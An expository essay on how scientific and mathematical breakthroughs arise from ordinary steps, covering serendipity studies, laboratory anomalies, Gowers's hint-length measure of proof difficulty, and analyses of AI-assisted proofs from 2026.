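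Penzias and Wilson still did not know what they had found. George Gamow and his colleagues had predicted such radiation in the 1940s, but Penzias and Wilson had not heard of the prediction. During a telephone call, Penzias happened to mention the noise to another radio astronomer, who knew that a group at Princeton was building a receiver to look for this radiation. The call was lucky, but the Princeton group would probably have found the radiation soon anyway.

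### Kinds of serendipity

Horace Walpole coined "serendipity" in 1754 from a tale about three princes who kept discovering, by accident and sagacity, things they were not looking for. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber traced the word's history in a book they wrote in 1958 but did not publish in English until 2004 (Heinze 2005). Merton had defined the serendipity pattern in 1948 as observing something unanticipated, anomalous and "strategic" that prompts a new theory. By "strategic" he meant that the observation bears on a general question. Whether an observation is strategic depends partly on the observer, since one physicist may see a clue in a fogged photographic plate that another would dismiss as faulty.

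Yaqub spent six months in Merton's archive and collected 118 examples. He classified discoveries by whether the researcher had a definite problem in mind and by which problem the discovery solved.

| Type | Researcher's aim | What the discovery solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | A definite problem | A different problem | Investigators of a mustard gas accident found a lead to cancer chemotherapy |
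| Mertonian | A definite problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove and found how to make rubber withstand heat |
| Bushian | No definite problem | An existing problem | Constantin Fahlberg tasted something sweet on his hands and found saccharin |
| Stephanian | No definite problem | A problem that arose later | Édouard Benedictus dropped a coated flask that cracked but held together, and later made safety glass |

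Yaqub also describes four mechanisms, and he thinks serendipity needs all of them to some degree. Theory makes a result stand out as odd, an observer has the habits or instruments to see it, an error produces conditions nobody would have chosen, and a network of people connects the finding with someone who can use it. The discovery of penicillin involved all four. Errors mostly change what happens, while the other three mechanisms affect whether anybody notices and pursues the result.

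The collection can't show how common such discoveries are. Merton suspected that many of the anecdotes were exaggerated or invented, and Yaqub required only that they be plausible. The collection also leaves out people who had similar accidents and discarded the results. Copeland, a philosopher at Delft, adds that most philosophical accounts concentrate on the discoverer's mind or on what followed the accident, and neglect the encounter itself.

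### Unexpected results in working laboratories

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, recording their weekly meetings before anyone knew which projects would succeed. In *How scientists think*, he explains that the scientists often could not remember afterwards how an idea had developed, so interviews and notebooks were a poor substitute for the recordings.

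In four meetings of one laboratory, the scientists reported 70 results. Of these, 22 matched their predictions, 18 were unexpected, and 30 came from exploratory experiments with no prediction. Twelve of the 18 unexpected results led someone to propose a new hypothesis. The group discussed the unexpected results in 176 exchanges, compared with 23 for the expected ones.

*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004) reports a larger count, from twelve meetings in three laboratories. Of 417 results, 223 (53%) contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists first blamed the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of these and offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27. They followed up 154, and the unexpected result recurred in 84. They then offered a theoretical explanation for 51 of those 84 and blamed the method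 for the other 33.

Following up a surprise was thus an ordinary step in these laboratories, with a probability of 69%, or about half a bit of surprisal. The next step was usually ordinary too. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and 97 of them compared one biological system with another. Scientists found 31 of the 99 by searching a database for genes with similar sequences.

These were elite groups in a single field, and the recordings include only results that somebody thought worth presenting. They would miss, for example, a contaminated plate that a student had thrown away earlier in the week. Dunbar also found that scientists ignored unexpected results early in a project unless the results contradicted a central assumption of the field.

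### When to ignore an anomaly

Scientists have good reason to suspect the method first when a result is unexpected. Woo and Walsh (2025), in *The Cycle of Doubt*, call the production of data "riddled with potential failures". Fleming told students never to neglect an odd result, but he also said it would usually be a false alarm. In the larger count, scientists found a theoretical explanation for only a third of the results they followed up, and few of those can have been important.

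Quick repeat tests can remove most of the errors. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 odd results are real, that a real effect always reappears, and that an error reappears one time in ten. After one repeat, all 100 real effects remain, along with 990 errors. A second repeat reduces the errors to 99, and a third to about 10. The three rounds take about 11,300 tests, or 113 for each real effect. That is worthwhile if a test takes an afternoon, but probably not if it takes a year.

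Repeating a measurement does not reveal an error that is built into the equipment. In 2011, over thousands of events, the OPERA experiment in Italy measured neutrinos arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The main cause was a loose fibre-optic cable. Penzias and Wilson's noise could easily have had a similar explanation, so they had to rule out one source after another.

A cautious investigator who ignores most anomalies will usually be right about each one, but will miss every discovery of this kind by ignoring them all. A mild optimizer can end up ignoring them all. If experts would pursue an odd result one time in five, a stepwise quantilizer that draws from the best tenth of actions could always pursue it. If they would pursue it one time in a thousand, the quantilizer could raise the chance to at most 1%. Both cases require a score that ranks the follow-up highly,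 and a score based on the most likely outcome would favour throwing the plate away.

Routine precautions can prevent an anomaly from occurring, as well as from being followed up. Yaqub describes how careful biologists kept the lighting constant when they measured the survival of bacteria after ultraviolet irradiation, and so missed that daylight helps bacteria recover. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco discovered this effect because they were less careful about where they left their dishes. The physicist Max Delbrück called this the principle of "limited sloppiness". Sloppiness helps only if the experimenter can later trace what varied.

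The discovery of the bacteria that cause most stomach ulcers involved a similar accident. Barry Marshall's laboratory in Australia threw away its culture plates if nothing had grown in 48 hours, and for months nothing did. The bacteria appeared only when some plates stayed in the incubator for five days over an Easter weekend. Leaving a plate for longer is harmless, but a base distribution that imitated the laboratory's usual practice would have given it almost no probability. In 1984, Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis. The same distribution would have given this step almost no probability either, but a cautious system would have been right to refuse it, and trials of antibiotics in patients later provided better evidence.

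## Whether proofs can be found by natural steps

Mathematics is an unusually clean test of whether breakthroughs consist of ordinary steps. Lucky accidents like a forgotten culture plate play little part in it, and a calculation gives everyone the same result, so nearly all the surprisal on the way to a proof comes from the mathematician's choices. Other people can also check every step, and programs called proof assistants now do this for many theorems. But a correct proof doesn't have to show how anyone thought of it. Many proofs begin with a formula that seems to come from nowhere, and its purpose becomes clear only at the end.

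### One proof, with and without the trick

There are a thousand consecutive whole numbers with no prime among them. The usual proof starts with the product N = 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 1,001. Then N + 2 is divisible by 2, N + 3 is divisible by 3, and so on up to N + 1,001, which is divisible by 1,001, so none of these thousand numbers is prime.

The proof is easy to check, but a reader may wonder why anyone would think of multiplying the first 1,001 numbers together. One way to arrive at the idea is to look for a thousand consecutive numbers with a known divisor for each, since naming a divisor is the simplest way to show that a number is not prime. We leave the starting point N undecided for now. If N is divisible by 7, so is N + 7, and in general N + k is divisible by k whenever N is. This doesn't help when k is 1, because 1 divides everything, so we let k run from 2 to 1,001. N then has to be divisible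 by every number in that range, and the obvious choice is their product.

In the second version, the product stays unspecified until the argument has shown what it must satisfy. *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) lists this technique among general ways to find examples. It finds an example that is easy to prove correct, not the smallest one. N has 2,571 digits, whereas the first run of a thousand non-primes starts at about 1.7 quadrillion, which has 16 digits.

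The Hungarian mathematician George Pólya, who wrote *How to Solve It*, made the same comparison in 1949 with a harder theorem, an inequality about infinite sums. His short proof began with a strange sequence of multipliers. To explain them, he started from a natural attempt that the short proof leaves out. That attempt fails because it uses a standard inequality between two kinds of average, which is too weak when the numbers are very unequal. The multipliers fix this by making the numbers more nearly equal.

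### What makes a step motivated

In 2020, the philosopher Rebecca Morris proposed calling a proof *motivated* if mathematicians can identify what each step is meant to do and where it could reasonably have come from. Gowers (2026), in *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, uses the term similarly, for a presentation that makes clear where the ideas come from. He complains that much of the mathematical literature is full of definitions and lemmas whose use becomes clear only well after they appear.

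Gowers also cares about motivation because people find long proofs even though the number of possible sequences of moves multiplies with every step. They must therefore have ways of ignoring nearly all the options. *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (Azerbayev, 2022) lists explaining why people can find such proofs as one aim of Gowers's research programme. Gowers hopes that a fairly small set of standard moves will generate every motivated proof, including those that mathematicians now present with what he calls a rabbit out of a hat.

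The difficult case is a step that brings in a known theorem. Without some restriction, a proof could use any theorem at any point, and even a step that seemed to come from nowhere would count as motivated. In *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, Gowers (2022) suggests that such a step is motivated if the searcher first identifies a feature the problem ought to have, and exactly one known result would supply it. If two or three results would supply it, he allows a small search among them. This rule is close to a cap on surprisal, since a choice among three equally good results has only about 1.6 bits.

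People also guide a search by judging what is likely to be true. To prove that P implies Q, a mathematician often looks for an intermediate statement R that follows from P and implies Q. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, points out that there may be several candidates for R, and the mathematician has to decide which to try first and when to give up on it. These judgements save a great deal of time when they are right, but a wrong one shared by a whole field can keep everybody from finding the answer.

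A motivated proof may still have been hard to find, because Morris's definition concerns only where a step could reasonably have come from. A proof like the earlier twelve-step example, with ten reasonable moves at each step and only one that works, can be fully motivated and still have 40 bits of surprisal.

### Measuring a proof by its hints

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians explain and discuss a proof by an OpenAI model. In it, Gowers proposes a way to measure how difficult a proof is. His measure starts from the shortest sequence of hints, written in bits, that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. He calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after a standard measure of how complicated a piece of data is, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

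An expert could do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2ᵏ possible hints of that length. Gowers therefore suggests measuring difficulty by something like

2ᵏ + t,

where t is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof once they have the hints. Suppose an expert would need 100,000 hours with no hints, 1,000 hours with a six-bit hint and 10 hours with a twelve-bit hint. If testing a hint takes an hour, the totals are 100,001, 1,064 and 4,106. The six-bit hint gives the lowest total, so the difficulty is about 1,064 hours.

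The time saved by hints depends largely on the assumption that a wrong hint fails within an hour. If the expert had to work for 1,000 hours before abandoning each one, trying 64 possible hints would take 64,000 hours, not much less than working without any. Gowers acknowledges that his formula leaves out the time spent exploring the possible hints, and says one can adjust for this.

He also corrects for hints that are short but very surprising. He imagines a book of common hints in which the most useful have the shortest codes. "Look for a proof" and "look for a counterexample" might take one bit each. But if experts are almost sure that a statement is true, the advice to look for a counterexample gives them far more than one bit of information. An expert who would have looked for one with a probability of one in fifty gains about 5.6 bits from the advice.

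Some proofs are simple but use ideas that, in Gowers's phrase, have "no right to work". His example of a truly surprising proof is the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. The problem is, in effect, to find how many cards one can lay out in a many-featured version of the game Set without three of them forming a set. The proof is only a few pages long, but its method was unlike anything Gowers had thought of trying.

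### The unit distance problem

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points one unit apart on a line gives n − 1 pairs, and arranging them in a square grid gives about 2n (OpenAI, 2026).

Erdős improved on this by using a longer distance in the grid. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². At a distance of √325, or about 18, it has 24. Shrinking a large grid until that distance becomes one unit gives about twelve pairs for every point. Bigger grids allow distances with still more partners, and the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n increases, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The best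 upper limit, which dates from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, for a fixed δ > 0. Sawin (2026) then showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that the exponent can be greater than 1.014.

The construction generalizes Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers. These are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. They belong to one of many number systems called *number fields*. A field's degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its elements. The field containing the Gaussian integers has degree two, while OpenAI's model used a sequence of fields whose degree grows without limit. The whole-number-like elements of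 such a field form a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, and the proof projects part of a suitably scaled lattice onto the plane. The proof also shows that many elements have size exactly 1, so adding one of them to a point moves the point exactly one unit.

An example with invented numbers shows why a growing degree helps. Suppose the construction gives 1,000ᶠ points, each with 2ᶠ partners at unit distance, where f rises with the degree. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point in a set of n has about n^0.1 partners, and the number of pairs grows like n^1.1. Each increase of 1 in f multiplies the points by 1,000 and the partners per point by 2, so the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

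For this to work, the fields must not become too irregular as their degree rises. A 1964 theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich guarantees that suitable fields exist. Number theorists knew the theorem well, and Alon and colleagues trace most of the other ingredients to earlier work too.

### Three hints

Gowers suggests that an expert might have found the disproof with the following hints. The wording of the first two is from Alon and colleagues.

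1. "Look for a counterexample."
2. "Take the best known construction and generalize it."
3. Use number fields of higher and higher degree, while keeping the primes involved below a fixed size.

The first hint would take one bit in the imaginary book, but Gowers counts it as more because most experts believed the conjecture. He had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove it. The second is advice that applies to almost any problem. Gowers thinks it is natural to try other number systems once a mathematician treats the grid points as Gaussian integers. The third, from Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, is more specific. Sawin thought it would have led to substantial progress but probably would not have reduced the rest to an exercise.

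Gowers concludes that the total length is fairly short, even after allowing for surprise. If an idea was already in print, an expert would either know it or need only a general hint to look it up.

The shortest hints may also lead to a simpler proof than the one the searcher found. OpenAI's model used many different primes and had to balance their number against the irregularity of the fields. After reading its proof, Sawin realized that a single prime would be enough.

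### Why people had not taken the route

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, lists four requirements for finding the proof. A good mathematician had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory, a branch of number theory, to see that existing results would complete the argument.

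If each condition had an independent one-in-ten chance of holding for a given mathematician, all four would hold for one in 10,000, which is about 13 bits of surprise. The first condition was probably common among combinatorial geometers, since Noga Alon believes that all of them had thought about the problem. But few of them know much class field theory, and some mathematicians who do had never heard of the problem. The conditions were therefore probably less likely to hold together than multiplying their separate chances suggests.

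Sawin explains why even someone who tried other number fields might have stopped. The natural generalization is to choose one field and take more and more of its elements, but this gives exactly Erdős's bound again for every field. Nothing in that result suggests that fields of higher degree would be better, so there is no reason to try a sequence of them. The successful approach instead keeps the elements within a fixed size and raises the degree.

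Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He thought of raising the degree, but he calls this a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He would also have had to decide how large the primes should be, how large a region to use, whether to take large products, and how the primes should factorize in the new fields. If each of these four decisions had three plausible options, there would be 81 combinations, and working out the consequences of even one is slow.

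Tsimerman's account suggests that the decisive idea was not extremely improbable, at least for a number theorist already looking for a counterexample. Such a person would have been much less likely to spend weeks on it without any sign of progress. The model did not seem to have this limitation. Arul Shankar, who read its chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers), says most of that text went into constructing a counterexample. The model tried many ideas quickly before settling on the right one. But Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that outside experts saw only an edited version, so the model's dead ends are hard to count.

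Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof. She adds that they had no particular reason to assemble or look for one. Her claim is hard to test now, and she made it after seeing the answer.

Events after the announcement give her some support. Within about a week, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) used number fields of growing degree to disprove another famous conjecture of Erdős, made with Endre Szemerédi. The conjecture is roughly that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. Experts evidently needed little time to use the third hint elsewhere once it was public, but by then they also had a complete worked example, which gave them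 much more information than the hint alone.

### A proof that probably needed longer hints

When Gowers first heard about the result, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon have nothing left to do, and was relieved the next morning to learn that it was a disproof. He had expected a proof to need a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

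He compares this with the work of Larry Guth and Nets Katz on a closely related question of Erdős, which asks how few different distances n points can have between them. A square grid has about n/√(log n). Guth and Katz proved in 2010 that every arrangement has at least about n/log n.

Guth and Katz's proof builds on an idea of György Elekes and Micha Sharir. For any two points p and q in the plane, the ways of sliding and rotating the plane that move p onto q form a line in a three-dimensional space, given suitable coordinates. If the points in one pair are as far apart as the points in another, one motion carries the first pair onto the second, so two of these lines meet. Repeated distances can therefore be counted by counting where lines cross. Guth and Katz limited the number of crossings with polynomials, partly by using the surface where a polynomial equals zero to cut space into cells.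 Erdős's question, as stated, involves neither a third dimension nor polynomials.

Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed a much longer sequence of hints for this proof, though he admits he is speculating wildly. The number of hints also depends on when the expert is working. In 2008 Zeev Dvir used polynomials to solve a related problem in a few pages, and Guth and Katz had already adapted his method to lines in space before this proof. An expert in 2010 would therefore have needed fewer hints than one in 2000, because earlier papers had resolved part of the difficulty. Part of the difficulty of the unit distance disproof was also resolved earlier, in number theory that took decades to develop.

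### Routes written afterwards

Someone who already knows a proof can usually find a natural-looking path to it, but that doesn't show the path was easy to find beforehand. Tsimerman warns that it is tempting to "declare it obvious after the fact". Terence Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, from July 2026, looks for a minimal route to the results that uses as little algebraic number theory as possible. Such work is useful for understanding the disproof, but Tao already knew which results he was aiming for.

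Gowers's three hints have the same weakness, since he chose them after reading the answer. A hint such as "generalize the best known construction" may provide more information than it seems to, depending on how many other generalizations looked equally good. Gowers sees a similar danger in his work on motivated proofs, where a researcher who cannot explain a step could simply add a new principle to the list of standard moves. To guard against this, he asks whether the explanation would convince an undergraduate who wondered how anyone thought of the step. That tests whether a reader can follow the reasoning, but not whether someone looking for the proof would have chosen that step over the alternatives.

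Gowers says that AI models learn mostly from tidied-up proofs that leave out the search, and he thinks this may be one reason they still seem worse than people at recognizing unpromising approaches. His group is building a database of proofs that gives a reason for each step, and had a working prototype by March 2026. Unless contributors also record their failed attempts, the database will contain many more examples of good approaches than of bad ones.

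### Attempts to measure surprise in proofs

Nobody seems to have measured the length of a hint sequence for a research-level proof, but two papers from 2026 measure something related. Both use Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written for the proof assistant Lean. Mathlib keeps a dated record of every change, so researchers can see which results it contained when someone added a new proof.

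*PriorProof* (2026) lists the earlier results that a proof relies on and calculates how surprising that selection was, given the library as it stood at the time. This detects unusual choices of earlier results, much as studies of unusual journal pairs do for scientific papers. It can't show how many other results the proof's author tried.

In *Proof Perplexity*, Das and Banerjee (2026) score each step of a proof by how easily an automated prover can rebuild it from earlier material and by whether it resembles anything already in the library. A step counts as unsurprising only if it is easy to rebuild and resembles something in the library. They applied the method to a proof by Anthropic's Claude about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The proof's formal version has 2,399 steps. One inequality in the proof was easy to rebuild but combined familiar ingredients in an unusual way, and Anthropic's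 report had also identified it as the new idea.

The overall scores are less informative, because 1,992 of the steps (83%) received the maximum surprisal, about nine bits, so the scores can't show which step was the largest leap. The method also gave the maximum to an inequality that John von Neumann proved in 1937, only because nobody had yet added it to Mathlib. Das and Banerjee say their measure shows what a prover cannot recover from the library and does not count new mathematical ideas.

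A more direct test would use a model whose training data end before May 2026. Researchers could ask it to settle the unit distance conjecture thousands of times, with no hints, the first hint, the first two, or all three. If it succeeded once in 10,000 attempts without a hint and once in 100 with the first, that hint would have made success 100 times as likely, a gain of about 6.6 bits. To measure how long the model takes to abandon a wrong direction, some runs should include misleading hints that sound just as sensible, such as advice to try to prove the conjecture.

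## What the AI proofs of 2026 show about the size of steps

AI systems settled several more famous problems in the six months after the unit distance disproof. Experts had expected some of them to need new concepts, so the proofs help show how far combinations of known ideas can go.

The clearest case is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

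In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended this function to complex numbers and found that the points where it equals zero govern how irregularly the primes are spread. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that this real part is always ½. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that it never exceeds some fixed number θ below 1. If so, the error in the standard estimate for the number of primes up to x grows no faster than roughly x^θ.

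OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October 2026, along with several hundred other results. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof relies on hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new ones. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who helped develop some of the techniques it uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and other experts have worked through the argument, so his judgement is better informed than any yet possible for some other AI proofs.

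A proof can be very hard to find even if it only combines well-known ideas. Suppose a number theorist knows 300 standard tools and a proof needs a particular five of them. There are about 20 billion ways to choose five tools from 300, so picking the right five at random would have about 34 bits of surprisal. But if the number theorist chose one tool at a time and could tell whether each was right, they would need at most 1,500 tries. We therefore can't infer from a proof's lack of new concepts whether finding it took a lucky guess or a series of manageable choices.

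### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. They released the proof as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several checking programs. They also checked whether the code expressed the actual hypothesis and whether the proof relied on a loophole in the software (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

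In March, Terence Tao had said that a proof would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Mathematicians have found no new type of mathematics in the proof so far, but they are still working to understand it. Williams writes that the proof is too long, broad and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains new ideas useful elsewhere. What people know of it is consistent with Tao's other possibility, a new connection between separate areas.

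*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account, which describes one step in some detail. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials over a finite number system replace whole numbers. That version comes down to counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial has no more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so if it has degree 1,000 and a zero repeated ten times at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

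Vanishing several times means that the polynomial's derivatives are zero as well, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude imitated the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, one for each repeat. A theta lift is a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts when X is a million.

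Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but also asked what else the length could have been. Both reactions are reasonable. Stepanov's method typically uses a number of repeats close to the square root of the size of the number system, so a length of √X follows the analogy closely. But few people would have considered a chain of a thousand lifts before taking the analogy that far.

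Alpöge says there were tens of such moments. He also says that he set the direction by trying to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem and finding the right setting for them, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. The timeline in his letter begins on 6 October with an OpenAI result about a determinant related to Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general hypothesis. By his account, the proof came from a human choice of direction and then many steps, some of which surprised an expert who was following closely.

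Such a long proof could hardly have come from a single guess, but Lean lets the searcher find and correct each error separately. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it will help prove the theorem, so the searcher also needs another way to judge progress.

The result surprised forecasters too. When asked, Claude estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window, which is about 11 bits of surprisal. That figure measures how surprising the result and its timing were, not the size of any step.

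### The Jacobian counterexample

A much shorter result settled the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that take several complex numbers and return equally many, each calculated by a polynomial. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, different inputs that are close enough together give different outputs. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose determinant is a non-zero constant can be reversed by another polynomial map, which would mean that no two inputs, however far apart, give the same output.

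In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. It sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed this with the proof assistant Isabelle and extended the counterexample to every dimension above three. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

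Tao (2026) writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the map looks at first "like a massive miracle". Its formulas have degree seven, so the Jacobian determinant could have degree up to 18, and 1,329 coefficients have to vanish for it to be constant. Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so nobody would expect to find a solution by trying polynomials at random.

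Tao then gives a more natural route, which starts from multiplying two simple polynomials in variables s and t:

(as + bt) × (cs² + dst + et²)

The product is a cubic, and a typical cubic has three different linear factors. Any one of them can be the first polynomial, with the other two multiplied together as the second. Three different inputs therefore give the same output, as required for the counterexample.

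Multiplication also has to be one-to-one at close range. Here the only threat is a linear factor that coincides with one of the factors of the quadratic. If they are distinct, a small change to the cubic moves each factor only slightly, so it remains clear which one came from the first polynomial. Tao guarantees this by requiring

a²e − abd + b²c = 1,

because the left-hand side is zero exactly when the two polynomials share a factor. The condition also rules out trivial repeats, such as doubling one polynomial and halving the other.

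Five coefficients and one condition leave a four-dimensional set of inputs, but this set has the wrong shape: no polynomial change of coordinates turns it into ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao therefore takes a three-dimensional slice, by fixing one combination of the cubic's coefficients. Up to symmetry there are only three kinds of slice to try. One of them fixes the coefficient of s²t at 1, so that ad + bc = 1, and the resulting set turns out to be ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise. Changing to suitable coordinates gives Claude's map, apart from trivial rescaling. The three points with the same output correspond to the three ways of splitting

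s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2).

Each step on this route has a clear purpose, and choosing among three kinds of slice takes less than two bits of information. But Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why one slice works, although he can verify it by calculation. More importantly, the route begins with multiplying polynomials, which nothing in the conjecture suggests. Tao knew the map and had seen a geometric explanation of it before he wrote his own, so his route can't show how likely a searcher was to start in the right place.

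Claude may have found the map in a different way. The map has only 16 terms when written out in full. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, shows that some simple properties explain which terms appear, though not their coefficients. A searcher who started from such properties would have had to find 16 coefficients instead of 360. If each coefficient had 20 possible values, there would still be more than 10²⁰ combinations, so the searcher would have had to solve equations instead of guessing.

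The long wait for a counterexample is weak evidence that finding it took a leap. In Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt*, Litt, a mathematician, discusses a counterexample built from a multiplication map of this kind. He says people believed the conjecture it refuted mainly because nobody had found a counterexample, and had little positive evidence for it. As with the unit distance conjecture, an idea can go unnoticed for a long time if most experts think there is nothing to find.

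### A search with its failures on record

An earlier result about the zeta function is much better documented, because Anthropic published an account of the search, including the failures. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, August 2026) proved that at least two thirds of the zeros lie on the line where the Riemann hypothesis places them all. The previous record, from 2020, was five twelfths. The proof of the full hypothesis has since superseded this result.

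The mathematics was close to existing work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery had assumed the Riemann hypothesis and studied how often zeros coincide. If a zero occurs m times, then m² ≥ 2m − 1, because (m − 1)² can't be negative. Montgomery showed that, for N zeros counted with repeats, the sum of m² over the different zeros is at most about 4N/3. If D is the number of different zeros, adding up the inequality gives

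2N − D ≤ 4N/3, so D ≥ 2N/3.

Other mathematicians had recently asked in print what would follow if Montgomery's argument did not need the Riemann hypothesis. Claude removed the need for it by replacing the inequality about whole numbers with a similar one about matrices, which still works when some zeros are off the line. Das and Banerjee's measure singled out the matrix inequality as an unusual combination of familiar ingredients.

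Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* describes a 54-hour session in which one instance of Claude coordinated about sixty others through written instructions. Two of them supplied the core ideas. Another thirty were assigned to attempts on the Riemann hypothesis that failed, produced nothing useful or never ran. The rest mostly checked results, did supporting work or produced side results.

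One early attempt was to construct a mathematical space whose existence would have proved the hypothesis. It failed because a quantity that had to be positive was often negative. Twelve hours later, after the human in charge asked for more ideas, the coordinator proposed using this obstacle, because counting the negative directions might limit how many zeros could be off the line. The instance that took up the plan found that the count was always zero, so the plan was useless. It counted the positive directions instead and showed that at least half of the zeros were on the line. The human asked for two thirds, and another instance found the matrix inequality in about three hours.

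Turning an obstacle into a tool and trying the reverse of a failed plan are standard moves in mathematics. If two of about 32 serious attempts produced a core idea, each attempt had a chance of about one in 16, or four bits of surprisal. But about a thousand short-lived instances in an earlier session had contributed nothing to the proof, and including them raises the figure to about nine bits. Neither figure is a good measure of how hard this theorem was to find, because most of the failed attempts were aimed at the Riemann hypothesis itself, whereas the coordinator had already named a lesser result of this kind as the goal in its instructions for the first successful attempt. Claude also wrote the account, from its logs.

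### Mapping the proofs

Two studies compare the structure of AI proofs with that of human proofs. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used Claude to map five proofs written in Lean. The Riemann proof and OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow came from work with AI. The other three were human proofs, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Zador grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields of mathematics, then assigned each file of a proof to one field.

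The Riemann proof covered the most fields, with steps in 12. In 29% of the cases where one step used another, the two steps came from different fields. This supports the view that AI proofs draw on more of mathematics than human ones do. But if the steps were spread evenly over the 12 fields and linked at random, the figure would be about 92%. Most steps in the proof evidently build on others in the same field, as one would expect of ordinary mathematical work.

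Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns that he produced the whole map automatically. He sorted the steps of two proofs more roughly than the rest, using only file names. A proof's length may also affect how many fields it covers, since a proof of 17 million lines has more room for steps from different fields and may include background results that a shorter proof could import from a library.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, studied much easier mathematics. They asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, in order, using only the definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions. They then compared the results each proof cited with those cited in Thomas Heath's English translation. Their similarity score is the number of results both proofs cite, divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If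 one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C and D, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

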